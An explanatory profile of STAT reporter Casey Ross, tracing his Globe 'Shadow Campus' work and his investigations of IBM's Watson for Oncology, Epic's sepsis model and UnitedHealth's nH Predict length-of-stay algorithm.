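# Casey Ross: from business reporter to STAT's correspondent on AI in medicine

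## From the Boston Globe to STAT

Casey Ross is an American journalist who covers the use of artificial intelligence in medicine and health insurance for STAT, a health and medicine news site in Boston. He previously reported on business for the Boston Globe and the Cleveland Plain Dealer. His best-known work at STAT comes from two investigations. He and Ike Swetlitz reported on Watson for Oncology, software that IBM sold to hospitals to recommend cancer treatments. He and Bob Herman wrote "Denied by AI", a 2023 series about an algorithm that a UnitedHealth company used to predict when older patients would be ready to leave nursing homes.

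Little public information is available about his early career. According to *Casey Ross*, his short biography on STAT's site, he is a Vermont native who wrote for the Globe and the Plain Dealer before joining STAT. The only date it gives from his newspaper years is 2014, when he worked on the Spotlight Team, the Globe's investigative unit. AcademyHealth, an association of health researchers, called him a "veteran business journalist" in an earlier biography.

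### "Shadow Campus"

Ross's first well-documented investigation is "Shadow Campus", a Spotlight series on student housing that was prompted by a death. The Globe published it over three days in May 2014.

In April 2013 a fire broke out at 87 Linden Street in Allston, a Boston neighborhood full of student renters. Fourteen people lived in the house, including Binland Lee, a Boston University senior two weeks from graduating, whose bedroom was in the attic. *Off-Campus Student Housing* (Cormier and Garner, 2014), an article on what such rentals mean for property insurers, recounts that the fire trapped her there and she died of smoke inhalation. The Boston Globe (2014) called the house "blatantly illegal." It had basement bedrooms without permits, and Lee's unit had only one exit. *Shadow Campus*, a reading recommendation from Longform, instead says the whole house had only one exit, which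 would be a worse defect.

Jenn Abelson, Jonathan Saltzman, Todd Wallack and Ross reported the series, and Thomas Farragher edited it. The *Boston Globe* (2014) said the reporting took nine months. Counting back from May 2014, that puts the start around August 2013, a few months after the fire. This is earlier than the only year STAT's biography lists for Ross's work on Spotlight, so either he joined partway through or the biography gives just the year of publication.

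The three-day series began on Sunday with the story of how Lee died in the house on Linden Street. Monday's story covered the housing laws and how rarely the city enforced them, evidence that the house was not an isolated case. Tuesday's examined the big student landlords and how they did business. The series also included video and an interactive graphic on the shortage of dormitory beds.

The findings form a causal argument that starts with the colleges, because landlords' greed alone doesn't explain why so many students were looking for rooms. According to IRE, an American association of investigative reporters, Boston's colleges had added thousands of students without enough housing for them, broken promises to build more, and steered students toward one of the city's most notorious landlords. The students moved into the surrounding neighborhoods, where landlords packed them into apartments,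 many of which were firetraps or full of pests and broken locks. Absentee owners gradually replaced families.

The summaries of the series differ on how much the city was to blame. IRE says the housing regulators "seemed powerless or unwilling" to act. Those failings need different remedies, such as a new law if inspectors lack the power to fine, or new leadership if they ignore complaints. The third day's headline, "A devastating mismatch: city vs. scofflaw landlords", suggests the city was outmatched. IRE's *Extra Extra Monday*, a roundup of new investigations, is harsher, saying that city inspectors "virtually ignored" the overcrowding. Goldsmith Awards' *Shadow Campus* (2015), the notice that made the series a finalist for a national prize in investigative reporting, goes further and says city officials did nothing.

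Of the landlords, the series covered Anwar Faisal most closely, with a profile on the third day. Kennedy (2014), who taught at Northeastern University, responded to the series in *The Globe’s detailed look at student housing abuses*. Kennedy knew that many students lived badly and had assumed that the squalor was largely their own making, made worse by greedy landlords. After reading the series, Kennedy allowed that this might be true but thought it "just the beginning".

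The Globe kept reporting on Faisal after the series ended. In June, according to IRE's *Notorious landlord has another problem to explain*, the paper reported that Faisal was housing international high school students in a building on Commonwealth Avenue without the proper license. The dormitory was operating under a license meant for the New England Institute of Art. Boston University, which sold Faisal the building in 2006, considered the facade structurally unsound at the time. The license finding is stronger than the label "notorious" because anyone can look up what a license covers.

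The best guide to how officials responded is the dated list of stories in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* (2015), the page for the Globe's prize entry. On May 8, two days after the last installment, Boston's mayor, Martin Walsh, vowed a crackdown on off-campus housing. By June 4 the colleges were going to hand over data on where their students lived, but on August 21 the city was still pressing them for details of addresses, so the June undertaking had apparently not settled the matter. The Globe also reported that day on a request that the colleges add dormitories. The crackdown looks patchy, since a June 25 headline read "Inspection of cleared buildings limited". The courts were getting involved too. In mid-August a landlord rejected claims of negligence, and within a week the Globe reported that a family was preparing to sue over the fatal fire.

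The series got a quick political reaction, and the reporters kept checking on it. Nine of the sixteen items in the prize entry are follow-ups. But vows and requests are only early signs that students in Boston became safer. The number of violations fixed or beds built would be much better evidence, and the entry ends in August 2014, too soon to include either.

In 2015 the entry was a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize for public service, which went to The Post and Courier, a South Carolina newspaper, for a series on the killing of women in that state. The Pulitzer Prizes named the Boston Globe as the finalist and no individual reporter, and the public service winners listed on the same page are also all news organizations. Ross's biography calls him a Pulitzer finalist for his Globe work, which is fair shorthand only for being part of the team. By contrast, the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page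 for his later UnitedHealth series names "Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT".

### The business of health care

Ross moved to Cleveland's Plain Dealer in late July 2015. In *Cleveland Plain Dealer hires health care biz reporter*, Roush (2015) printed the announcement by the paper's editor, George Rodrigue, who was expanding the business section and its consumer-protection news. Rodrigue described Ross as "a Pulitzer Prize finalist in business journalism", but there is no such Pulitzer category. The phrase probably combined Ross's background as a business reporter with the Globe's nomination for public service.

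The announcement said Ross would cover the business of health care and write "from the standpoint of both strategists and consumers", while a colleague, Brie Zeltner, covered the science of health. That division matters for his later work because a business reporter looking at a new medical product will want to know whether it works, as a science reporter would, but will also ask who is paying for it and what the seller promised.

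Much of Ross's later reporting is hard to follow without knowing who pays for older Americans' health care. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. Under traditional Medicare, the government pays hospitals, doctors and nursing homes directly. Under Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a set amount for each member, with more for sicker members, and the insurer pays for the care. The insurer uses whatever is left to cover its overheads and profit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plan receives $15,000 for a woman for the year and she breaks a hip. Thirty days in a nursing home at $400 a day would cost the plan $12,000. If she goes home after twenty days, the plan pays $8,000 and saves $4,000, whether or not she was ready to leave. Care after a hospital stay, whether in a nursing home, a rehabilitation hospital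 or the patient's own home, is called post-acute care. Insurers can limit it through prior authorization, the approval a provider must obtain before the plan will cover a service. An insurer can use this power to refuse treatment that would do the patient no good or care that the patient needs, and it saves money either way.

The sums are large because Medicare Advantage is large. Its plans now cover 55% of Medicare members, according to AHCJ's *How STAT News reporters investigated UnitedHealth’s health care empire* (2026). There is good evidence that plans respond to incentives to raise their income. In *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*, Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported that government auditors found two plans, HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin, had frequently exaggerated how much care their members needed, which brought in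 almost $180 million in overpayments over two years.

Outsiders have a harder time checking the spending side, where the insurer decides what to approve. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*, described UnitedHealth's review of how its insurance arm develops medical policies, the criteria that inform whether care is approved. The reviewers found minor issues but did not evaluate how the company applies the criteria. A sound policy does little to help a patient if the people or software applying it get the case wrong.

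### STAT

Ross soon left Cleveland for STAT, a new publication that John Henry, the Globe's owner since 2013, launched with Linda Henry in November 2015. Newsjunkie, a directory of news outlets, traces the idea to a 2014 dinner hosted by Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman. John Henry came to see a gap in the coverage of life-science companies in Boston and neighboring Cambridge. Rick Berke, formerly of the New York Times and Politico, became executive editor. STAT has the same owner as the Globe but a separate newsroom, so Ross was not rejoining his old paper.

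Ross joined STAT in 2016, according to his biography on the site, though his arrival is often misdated to 2015, the year STAT launched. The 2016 date fits his time in Cleveland, since he was a little over three months into his job at the Plain Dealer when STAT went live. He must have held that job for at least five months and less than a year and a half.

STAT was small when Ross joined, having opened with nearly two dozen staff, compared with roughly 100 by 2025. It was growing beyond Boston, which suited Ross, who lived in Ohio. Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, reported at the end of that year that STAT had reporters across the United States and was about to start a paid subscription for industry professionals who wanted more depth. Some of Ross's readers would therefore be buying, selling or approving the products he wrote about.

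Ross's titles changed as his subject narrowed. He was first a national correspondent, covering companies that were changing the drug and health care industries, according to his AcademyHealth biography. He later became national technology correspondent, the title The Journalist's Resource used in its account of "Denied by AI". By then, according to his STAT biography, he was examining artificial intelligence in medicine and the questions of safety, fairness and privacy it raises. In his Bluesky profile, Ross (2025) wrote more bluntly that he investigates "the injustices and unfairness" of American health care, especially where data and AI are involved.

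Ross's most recent title on record is Chief Investigative Reporter, Data & Technology. The source is The Org's *STAT*, a page in a commercial directory of company staff. It is less authoritative than a STAT masthead, but the title fits the work he was doing. He was still at STAT in March 2026, when Herman called him "my colleague" in a newsletter from STAT (2026).

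## Testing the claims made for hospital AI, 2017 to 2022

In spring 2017 Ross and Swetlitz began looking into Watson for Oncology, which IBM had been selling to hospitals since 2014. It was the cancer version of Watson, the computer system that became famous for winning the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Most of the press coverage was admiring, but MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had spent $60 million on its own Watson project and then given up on it.

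### Inside the training room

Ross and Swetlitz later explained to other health journalists how they investigated Watson, in *Uncovering the safety flaws in IBM's Watson supercomputer*. They started with old news stories and IBM's own documents about the product's design, then approached the company. They promised IBM only that they would look at the product thoroughly, and IBM let them interview its executives. Over several months they also talked to IBM's engineers and to doctors who used Watson in the United States and abroad, heard the sales pitch, and watched doctors and nurses work with the system. They sat in while specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained it. Their editors wanted regular progress memos, and they kept filing other stories throughout.

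STAT published the first story on September 5, 2017. Scientific American's reprint, *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, wrongly dates the original to 2016. Swetlitz discussed the new findings on the radio on September 6, 2017, in WBUR's *After 3 Years, IBM's Watson Disappoints In Cancer Care*.

The training session explains most of what the reporters found. Five IBM engineers met with three Sloan Kettering oncologists to teach Watson about bladder cancer. For each clinical scenario, the doctors decided which treatments Watson should show in green (recommended), orange (an alternative) or red (not recommended). In one scenario, a patient's cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. The other choice was more chemotherapy, this time with radiation, and the doctors had to pick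 the colors even though the evidence for that was thin too.

Hospital staff using the finished product typed in a patient's details and clicked "Ask Watson". The software then gave the advice that Sloan Kettering's doctors had trained it to give for similar patients. It searched the medical literature only for studies to display beside the recommendation. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, found that Watson sometimes suggested a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for a patient whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. In support, it cited a study of patients whose cancer had spread to the nodes, and it could not explain the choice to Kang.

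Watson's advice came from the preferences of a couple dozen doctors at one hospital and did not take into account whether earlier patients lived or died.

IBM described the product differently. One of its sales representatives said Watson could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care. Deborah DiSanzo, the head of Watson Health, told the reporters that the sheer amount of data removed any bias. IBM later said she had been talking about Watson in general. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers at Sloan Kettering, was more open, calling the hospital's influence "a very unapologetic bias". Seidman argued that where good trials are lacking, the next best thing is the judgment of people who have treated thousands of patients.

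That is a reasonable argument, since doctors often consult experienced colleagues, but a hospital buying the advice needs to know whose it is. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, one of only two US hospitals using the product, the medical director of thoracic oncology was telling patients they were getting "a worldwide consultation". Local differences also mattered. Researchers in South Korea reported that the national insurance system didn't cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. IBM answered that hospitals could customize the system and that it had convened international advisers.

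### What agreement with doctors can show

IBM's main evidence for Watson was "concordance", the rate at which the software's recommendations matched those of a hospital's own doctors. IBM's *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson*, a 2017 blog post, listed results from three Asian hospitals. At Manipal in Bangalore, India, Watson matched the hospital's panel of cancer specialists in 96% of lung cancer cases and 81% of colon cancer cases. At Gil Medical Center in Incheon, South Korea, the rate for certain stomach cancers was 49%, and IBM attributed the low figure to different guidelines and drug availability in the region. Ross and Swetlitz added an unpublished figure of about 33% from a hospital in Copenhagen, which dropped the project.

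None of these numbers measures whether patients did better. Suppose Watson agrees with the doctors on 96 patients out of 100. Those 96 get the treatment they would have had anyway. For the other four, either somebody was wrong or there were two reasonable options, and the study doesn't follow the patients to find out which. Similarly, the 33% match in Denmark doesn't prove that Watson's advice was bad for the other patients, though the Danish doctors thought it leaned too heavily on American studies. To find out whether Watson helped, IBM needed to compare the health of patients treated with and without it, and it had not completed any such study. All but one of the existing studies came from a paying customer, had IBM staff among the authors, or both.

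Andrew Norden, a senior doctor at Watson Health until August 2017, told the reporters that IBM didn't need a clinical trial before selling the product, any more than paratroopers need a randomized trial of parachutes. The comparison is poor because jumping without a parachute is fatal, while most patients without Watson still have an oncologist.

The best case for Watson came from UB Songdo Hospital in the capital of Mongolia, which employed no oncologists and whose doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Nan Chen, who managed the Watson program at a hospital in Thailand, said the Mongolian patients now benefited from top-level expertise. Chen's company was the majority owner of UB Songdo, so Chen had an interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible.

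Doctors elsewhere described more modest gains. S.P. Somashekhar of Manipal said Watson could do in seconds what took a board of 20 doctors a week. For every case the board discussed, there were five it couldn't get to. At Gil Medical Center, Uhn Lee said patients now went home with a packet explaining their options, and junior doctors could challenge their seniors using the survival figures on the screen. Watson may well have saved time and widened access to advice, but nobody had measured whether patients lived longer.

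IBM replied with a web page on the day of publication. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *IBM publishes ‘Get the Facts’ webpage after STAT investigation* that the company said Watson for Oncology was in more than 50 hospitals and had supported 14,000 people. IBM cited adoption, concordance and testimonials as proof of "a positive impact on oncology care". Ross and Swetlitz said IBM never contacted them to complain of an error or request a correction.

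### The internal slides

The story brought in tips. Ross and Swetlitz followed it with pieces on hospitals that used Watson as a marketing tool and on IBM's lobbying to exempt it from federal regulation. The work helped STAT win a 2017 award from SABEW, the business editors' society. In June 2018, Watson Health laid off staff and called the layoffs ordinary restructuring. More insiders came forward to dispute that, and STAT ran three stories in five days on delays and technical problems in the company's hospital business.

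Ross and Swetlitz then obtained internal IBM documents after months of reporting, and published their findings on July 25, 2018. The most important documents were slides that Norden had presented in June and July 2017, while he was deputy chief health officer of Watson Health. IBM had published its blog post on concordance under that job title, without a name. So IBM already had a damning internal assessment of the product while Ross and Swetlitz were reporting their first story, and Norden had defended the product to them without a trial to support it.

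Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) has the fullest summary of the slides. Customers had complained that Watson's advice was often inaccurate and conflicted with national treatment guidelines. A doctor at Jupiter, the Florida hospital the reporters had visited, told IBM executives that the hospital had bought the product "for marketing" and couldn't use it for most cases. The slides also indicated that IBM had designed studies to produce favorable results, which makes the concordance figures look even weaker.

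Much of the trouble came from how Watson was trained. Engineers had compiled a small set of synthetic cases, or invented patients, and one or two doctors had supplied the treatment recommendations. IBM had chosen the number of cases "without statistical input". In one example from the slides, Watson recommended a drug for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. The drug carried a black box warning, the strongest kind on a US drug label, against its use in patients with serious bleeding.

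Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the unsafe examples came from IBM's testing of the system and that no actual patient had received such advice. This may be true of the man with lung cancer, and testing is meant to catch such mistakes. It is a weaker answer to the rest of the slides. According to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*, customers as well as IBM's own specialists had found "multiple examples" of unsafe recommendations.

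Nobody reported that a patient had been harmed. Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, went further and wrote that no patients were harmed. Becker's Hospital Review, in *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, made only the weaker claim that STAT reported no deaths. In most hospitals an oncologist would have noticed a dangerous suggestion. The Mongolian hospital is the worrying case because its doctors had the least training to overrule the software.

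IBM and Sloan Kettering gave different accounts of the synthetic cases. IBM continued to say that it had trained Watson on data from real patients. Sloan Kettering said that it had started with real patients and that IBM then decided synthetic ones would work better. The hospital reasonably pointed out that standards of care change quickly and that old records show how doctors used to treat people. The slides also cast doubt on Ross and Swetlitz's statement, in STAT's first story, that later training sessions would use real Sloan Kettering cases. Real cases might not have improved the advice much, since Watson did not take outcomes into account either way. The greater damage was to IBM's credibility, because its executives had repeatedly told customers that the advice came from real patient data.

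In a statement that Morris quoted at length, IBM called the criticism neither accurate nor timely. The company said that it had issued 11 software releases in the past year, and that its products were in 230 hospitals and had supported more than 84,000 patients. Those totals are hard to compare with the previous September's figures of 50 hospitals and 14,000 people, because the later totals cover IBM's genomics products as well as Watson for Oncology.

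On the morning the story ran, IBM executive Lisa Rometty addressed Watson Health's staff. STAT obtained a recording, which Becker's Hospital Review summarized in *IBM addresses Watson Health woes by adding regional treatment advice, STAT finds*. Rometty said that the oncology business had missed its revenue target and that IBM would add real patient data and advice suited to different regions, two changes its critics had asked for. IBM responded that revenue from its oncology and genomics products had doubled every year. Oncology revenue could have grown that fast and still missed its target if it was small to begin with, but IBM gave no amounts.

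IBM was still publicly defending Watson in August, by which time the Wall Street Journal had reported that more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or cut back Watson cancer projects. DiSanzo wrote that people who read only certain media reports would get an "incomplete and inaccurate perspective", according to WRAL TechWire. John Kelly, an IBM senior vice president, responded to the Journal's story. Miliard listed Kelly's examples in *IBM responds to recent Watson media coverage*: the Mayo Clinic had increased enrollment in breast cancer trials by 80%, and the Department of Veterans Affairs had renewed a contract. But Mayo was using Watson for Clinical Trial Matching and the department was using Watson for Genomics, so neither example was about the product that Ross and Swetlitz had investigated. Sloan Kettering stood by that product and said it was "encouraged by its progress".

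Watson Health was already shrinking its hospital business in June 2018, citing soft demand, Healthcare Dive reported. Its final year was 2022, according to Telehealth and Telecare Aware, a trade site that faulted it for pursuing many lines of business without a solid record in its main ones. The STAT stories can't have been the only cause of its decline, because the layoffs came before the slides were published, and a product that hospitals "can't use" for most cases would have struggled even without press coverage.

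### Epic's sepsis model

Ross's next big subject was Epic Systems, of Verona, Wisconsin, a company with far more reach in American hospitals. Epic is the largest US vendor of electronic health records, and it builds predictive algorithms into the software doctors already use. In April 2020 Ross reported that dozens of hospitals were using one of these algorithms, the deterioration index, to predict which Covid-19 patients would become critically ill. KFF Health News' *Err on the side of patient care* summarized the report. Normally a hospital would first test such a tool on hundreds of patients, but the pandemic left no time for that.

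The more serious problem was with sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Early treatment saves lives, and Epic marketed a model to hospitals that it said would warn them early. In June 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model. They measured its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it gave a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its fact sheet, but the Michigan team measured 0.63.

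Mind Matters' *An Epic Failure* (2021) gives the raw counts. Among 38,455 cases, 2,552 involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 843 of those and missed the other 1,709. It also raised 6,128 false alarms, so a doctor would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The result depends partly on the score each hospital chooses as the trigger for an alert. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but produced more false alarms.

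Part of the gap came from a disagreement about how to define sepsis. Epic had trained its model on hospital billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, as MedCity News (2021) explained. A model trained that way will tend to flag patients whose doctors have already recognized the sepsis, so its warnings aren't much use. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan study, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. In Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021), he said that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently and that Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients.

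Ross published his own investigation on July 26, a month later. Michigan had tested one model in one health system, while Ross asked employees of several others about Epic's algorithms more broadly. According to *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, staff at several large systems told him that the sepsis model routinely failed to spot the condition in advance and often gave false alarms. Some hospitals saw benefits after refining it, though that took at least a year. The interviews suggest that the model's problems were not limited to Michigan, although they can't establish an error rate.

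Ross's story revealed that since 2017 Epic had run an "honor roll" program that paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting predictive algorithms and making other technical upgrades. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard specialist in health law, pointed out to Ross that Epic advertised how many hospitals used its algorithms while paying hospitals to use them. A buyer who took wide adoption as a sign of quality could be badly misled.

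Epic's reply was stronger than IBM's because it included mortality figures. The company said that Prisma Health had cut sepsis mortality by 22% after using the model and that Yale had cut it by 7%. This is the right kind of evidence, but a hospital that installs a sepsis alert is usually paying more attention to sepsis in general, and Epic's statement did not explain how either hospital had separated the model's effect from that of the added attention. Epic also said that the payment program was voluntary, that the sepsis model was free, and that hospitals could qualify with another vendor's model or one of their own.

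### Models that go stale

For the next project, Ross became a co-author of the research. STAT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how a sepsis model's performance changes over time after a hospital installs it, and they published their results in February 2022. The technical paper, *AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022), describes the method. Because neither Epic's model nor that of Dascena, a smaller competitor, was public, the team built its own versions from the lists of inputs that each company used. Dascena's list contained only age and six vital signs, such as heart rate and temperature, while Epic's had more than 40 items, including lab results, medications and diagnoses.

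The records came from about 50,000 intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019. For each patient, a model used 24 hours of data to predict sepsis six hours ahead. The team trained the models on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later years, as if a hospital had installed the software in 2010 and never updated it. They used a neural network and logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, and measured the performance of both by AUC.

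| Inputs and type of model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's list, neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic's list, logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Dascena's list, neural network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Dascena's list, logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |
| Epic's list without diagnosis codes, neural network | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
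| Epic's list without diagnosis codes, logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

By the end, the neural network with Epic's inputs was barely better than chance, mainly because Beth Israel had switched to a new edition of the standard diagnosis codes in October 2015. A model trained only on the old codes couldn't use the new ones. When the researchers removed the codes and retrained the network, most of the decline disappeared. But logistic regression lost 0.08 with or without the codes, so the switch was not the only cause of the declines.

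The most likely explanation is a change in medical practice. Over the decade, doctors at Beth Israel took fewer samples for infection testing in a patient's first ten hours in intensive care. The study's definition of sepsis depends partly on when doctors order those tests, so the average recorded onset moved from 9 hours to 12, changing what the models had to predict. Clinicians suggested to the team that hospital acquisitions had changed how the staff worked. *Lessons Learned from Misaligned Algorithms* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022) named the 2019 merger with Lahey Health, but the merger came at the very end of the data, so it can't explain a fall that began years earlier.

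The usual way of testing a model would have hidden all of this. When the team mixed patients from every year and split them at random into training and test groups, the network with Epic's inputs scored 0.787, the best result in the study, because its training data included both sets of codes. A vendor could report a score like that in good faith for a model that then failed in a hospital.

Yang and colleagues acknowledged two important limits of the study. They tested imitations of Epic's and Dascena's products, so the figures do not measure the products themselves, and a hospital that retrained its model regularly would have avoided some of the decline. The team also built models to predict death in intensive care and length of stay. nH Predict, the algorithm in Ross's later UnitedHealth reporting, estimates length of stay for nursing-home patients.

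In October 2022 STAT obtained Epic documents showing that the company had overhauled its sepsis model. *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported that Epic now advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it and was adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. A STAT newsletter (2022) presented the overhaul as following Ross's investigations. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that it had begun work on the new model in February 2021. If so, Epic started before either the Michigan paper or Ross's story came out, and the criticism can at most have influenced work already under way.

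In 2026 STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reported that the old version had sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals switched it off. Training the new version on a hospital's own records should help with differences between hospitals. But a model trained that way at Beth Israel would still have needed retraining after the hospital changed its codes in October 2015.

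## How Ross and Bob Herman investigated an insurer's algorithm

In November 2022 a source who ran nursing homes complained to Bob Herman, who covers the business of health care for STAT, that Medicare Advantage plans kept refusing to pay. The source mentioned offhand that the plans attributed everything to an algorithm that gave patients only 17 days. Herman told Weissmann (2024), in the podcast episode *Attack of the Medicare Machines*, that he then "went running to Casey Ross". Goldsmith Awards' *Denied by AI*, a short notice about the series, instead traces the tip to an employee at a small nursing home. In both accounts the source worked in a business that earns more when patients stay longer, so the reporters needed other evidence.

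Herman had joined STAT that year after more than five years covering health care at Axios. Before that, he had reported on insurers for Modern Healthcare. He knew how insurance companies made money, and Ross had spent several years checking what hospitals' algorithms could do.

Ross and Herman began with the public comments on new rules that Medicare officials had proposed for Medicare Advantage. Many of the hundreds of comments complained about NaviHealth, a company that manages post-acute care for insurers and that UnitedHealth bought in May 2020. A hospital case manager in Texas wrote that NaviHealth wouldn't approve a nursing home for anyone who could walk 50 feet, even someone who lived alone and had poor balance. Several lawyers had also commented, and the reporters reached patients and obtained confidential documents through them, according to The Journalist's Resource. Herman also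 remembered a podcast featuring Tom Scully, a former head of Medicare who had founded NaviHealth, and used it to get Scully on the phone. Scully still thought the company's approach was right because it cut waste, but he had sold NaviHealth in 2015 and told STAT, "I have no idea what United's doing."

### Frances Walter's 17 days

The first of the four articles, which the Pulitzer Prizes have reprinted, came out on March 13, 2023. It opens with Frances Walter, an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman who entered a nursing home in 2019 with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. On day 17 her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying.

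Walter's medical notes from that June recorded her pain at the top of the scale. She could not dress herself, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help, and she lived alone. To stay in care, she spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with little money. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that Walter was owed thousands of dollars for over three weeks of treatment.

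In a record from two days before the denial, a NaviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate while asserting that Walter no longer qualified for coverage. This is stronger evidence than the matching dates, which could be a coincidence. NaviHealth told STAT that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations". The doctor may have had other reasons, but the estimate was plainly part of the case for ending Walter's coverage.

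Her case is weaker evidence against UnitedHealth, which did not insure her and would not own NaviHealth for another 11 months. Dolores Millam's case is more direct, because UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, covered her when she broke her leg in the summer of 2020. Her doctor told her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks, but nH Predict estimated a stay of 15 days. Notice that payment had ended came at four o'clock on a Friday, a couple of days after the predicted date, when the nursing home was still moving her with a mechanical lift. Millam lost two appeals and stayed for nearly three months, at a cost of almost $40,000, before a judge ruled that the insurer should pay in full.

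These two cases show that the prediction could be badly wrong and that payment could still stop on schedule, but they don't show how often that happened, because few patients get as far as a judge. In an interview with McCarty Carino (2024), *When a senior is ill, can an algorithm decide length of care?*, Ross said that about 0.2% of patients appeal and win, as Walter did. STAT also found that appeals against Medicare Advantage denials rose 58% between 2020 and 2022, to nearly 150,000 a year. However, most of those appeals were over prior authorization, they involved many companies, and the program itself was growing.

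Scully had already talked about the algorithm on a podcast in 2020. The March article added patients' records, in which the predicted date could be compared with the date of the denial. Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, an award entry for the series, is too generous in crediting the article with uncovering "the very existence of the algorithm".

### How nH Predict works

NaviHealth ran the algorithm while the patient was still in the hospital, to gauge what care would be needed next, and again when the patient reached the nursing home. A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, typed in the main diagnosis and other illnesses, then answered questions from drop-down menus, including some about everyday abilities such as using a spoon, following a newspaper article or getting to the toilet. The algorithm also used the patient's age and living situation.

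The software then looked for similar people in a database of 6 million earlier patients. From their records, it produced a six-page report with scores for mobility and mental function, an estimated number of therapy hours, a length of stay and a target discharge date. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing in a lawsuit over the algorithm, lists a few other outputs, including the patient's chance of returning to the hospital and the help they would need at home.

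The case manager used the prediction to help decide when to review the patient's progress. At the review, the case manager could approve more days or send the file to a medical director, a physician who could approve or deny them. UnitedHealth describes much the same process in its filing, including the algorithm's role in timing the review, but stresses that the case manager makes the final decision on the date.

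One of STAT's charges is that the prediction was unreliable. It was based on an average, which can be right for a group and wrong for most of the people in it. Suppose ten patients need 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 16, 18, 20, 25 and 31 days to recover, an average of 17. If the insurer stops paying for all of them after 17 days, four lose care they need, and the sickest loses two weeks of it. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, told STAT that "the people who are the neediest are going to suffer". Herman gave the example of a basketball player who averages 27 points a game but doesn't score 27 every night.

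The earlier stays are also a poor measure of how long people need. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies bias in algorithms, pointed out that patients leave nursing homes early because they can't pay or their insurance is bad, and that family support and the layout of a patient's home matter too. Those early departures lower the average. But nursing homes also used to keep some patients longer than necessary because they could bill for it, as Ross and Herman have acknowledged, and those stays raise the average. Without the data, nobody outside the company can tell which effect is larger.

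NaviHealth said the records came from providers' reports on other Medicare Advantage members and included their location and "social vulnerability". It declined to give more detail on the sources and had published no study of how accurate the predictions were. Its main defense was that the tool only helped families and caregivers plan. That would make errors less harmful, but it doesn't show that the predictions were accurate.

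STAT had no error rate for nH Predict either. Nobody had tested it as researchers at Michigan had tested Epic's sepsis model, by counting missed cases and false alarms. Such a test would be hard to design, because once an insurer stops paying on the predicted day, many patients will leave on about that day, and the prediction will look accurate whether or not they were well.

### The employees' objections

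The March article drew on patients and records but had no sources inside the companies. At an editor's suggestion, Ross and Herman put a box at the bottom of it asking readers for their experiences with denials. Hundreds replied, and one of them became the reporters' first inside source. Ross and Herman also wrote to current and former employees they found on LinkedIn, with much less success.

The resulting article, published July 11, drew on interviews with five former NaviHealth employees and on internal messages from 2021. In the messages, staff in at least two states complained that medical directors were cutting off patients whom staff had clearly marked as not ready to leave. "It's still happening," one employee wrote. Two of the patients still needed days of intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care.

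The messages are good evidence because employees wrote them to one another at the time, without a reporter prompting them, but they are less clear about the cause. When staff complained about one medical director who repeatedly overruled them, a supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The doctor may have been relying on the algorithm's date, or may just have been careless or overworked. NaviHealth said it was unaware of these complaints and that it trained its medical directors to read every document in a case.

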